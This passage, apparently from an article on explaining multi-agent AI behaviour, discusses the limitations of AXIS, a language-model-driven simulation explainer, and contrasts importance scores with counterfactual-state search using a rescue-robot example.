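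The improvement in correctness may be smaller than it looks. AXIS produced an explanation after each round, and the researchers counted the one that the judge had rated highest for quality and correctness. The models without simulations had only one attempt. No people took part, and the judge tended to give low ratings to explanations without exact times and distances, even though people may not want those details.

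AXIS also did poorly when other vehicles behaved irrationally. Its language models never tested for such behaviour, apparently because they treated all drivers as sensible. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may choose better tests. But each request for a different manoeuvre applies to only one vehicle. If two robots had both waited when a joint push would have helped, AXIS could discover this only if forcing one robot to push would lead the other's policy to push too.

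### The same scores for different policies

Importance scores measure the consequences of actions, so they can be identical for teams that make decisions in different ways. Suppose that in each of two teams, both ground robots waited beside the obstacle. The first team's robots waited because they push only when the fire is out, and it was still burning. The second team's robots never push. The fixed-actions and joint-change rules give both teams the same scores, because neither robot could have gained anything by acting alone and a joint push would have gained 1.

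An operator would need to respond differently to each team. The first team will remove the obstacle once somebody has put out the fire, while the second needs retraining. The scores show only that pushing would have been better, but a search for counterfactual states would distinguish the teams, because it would find a nearby state in which the first team pushes and none in which the second does.

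Letting teammates follow their own policies reveals more, but only about the situations that come after the forced action. If the program makes robot 1 push while the fire is burning, robot 2 keeps waiting in both teams. The simulation never reaches a state in which the fire is out, so it can't show that robot 2 was waiting because of the fire.

CEMA comes closer to explaining the choice, since it compares worlds in which the agent acted with worlds in which it didn't. AXIS can change the situation directly by removing a vehicle and checking whether the car still changes lanes. If the car now stays in its lane, the language model has found a counterfactual state, though not necessarily the nearest one. For the rescue team, the equivalent test would be to put out the fire in the simulator and see whether the robots start to push.
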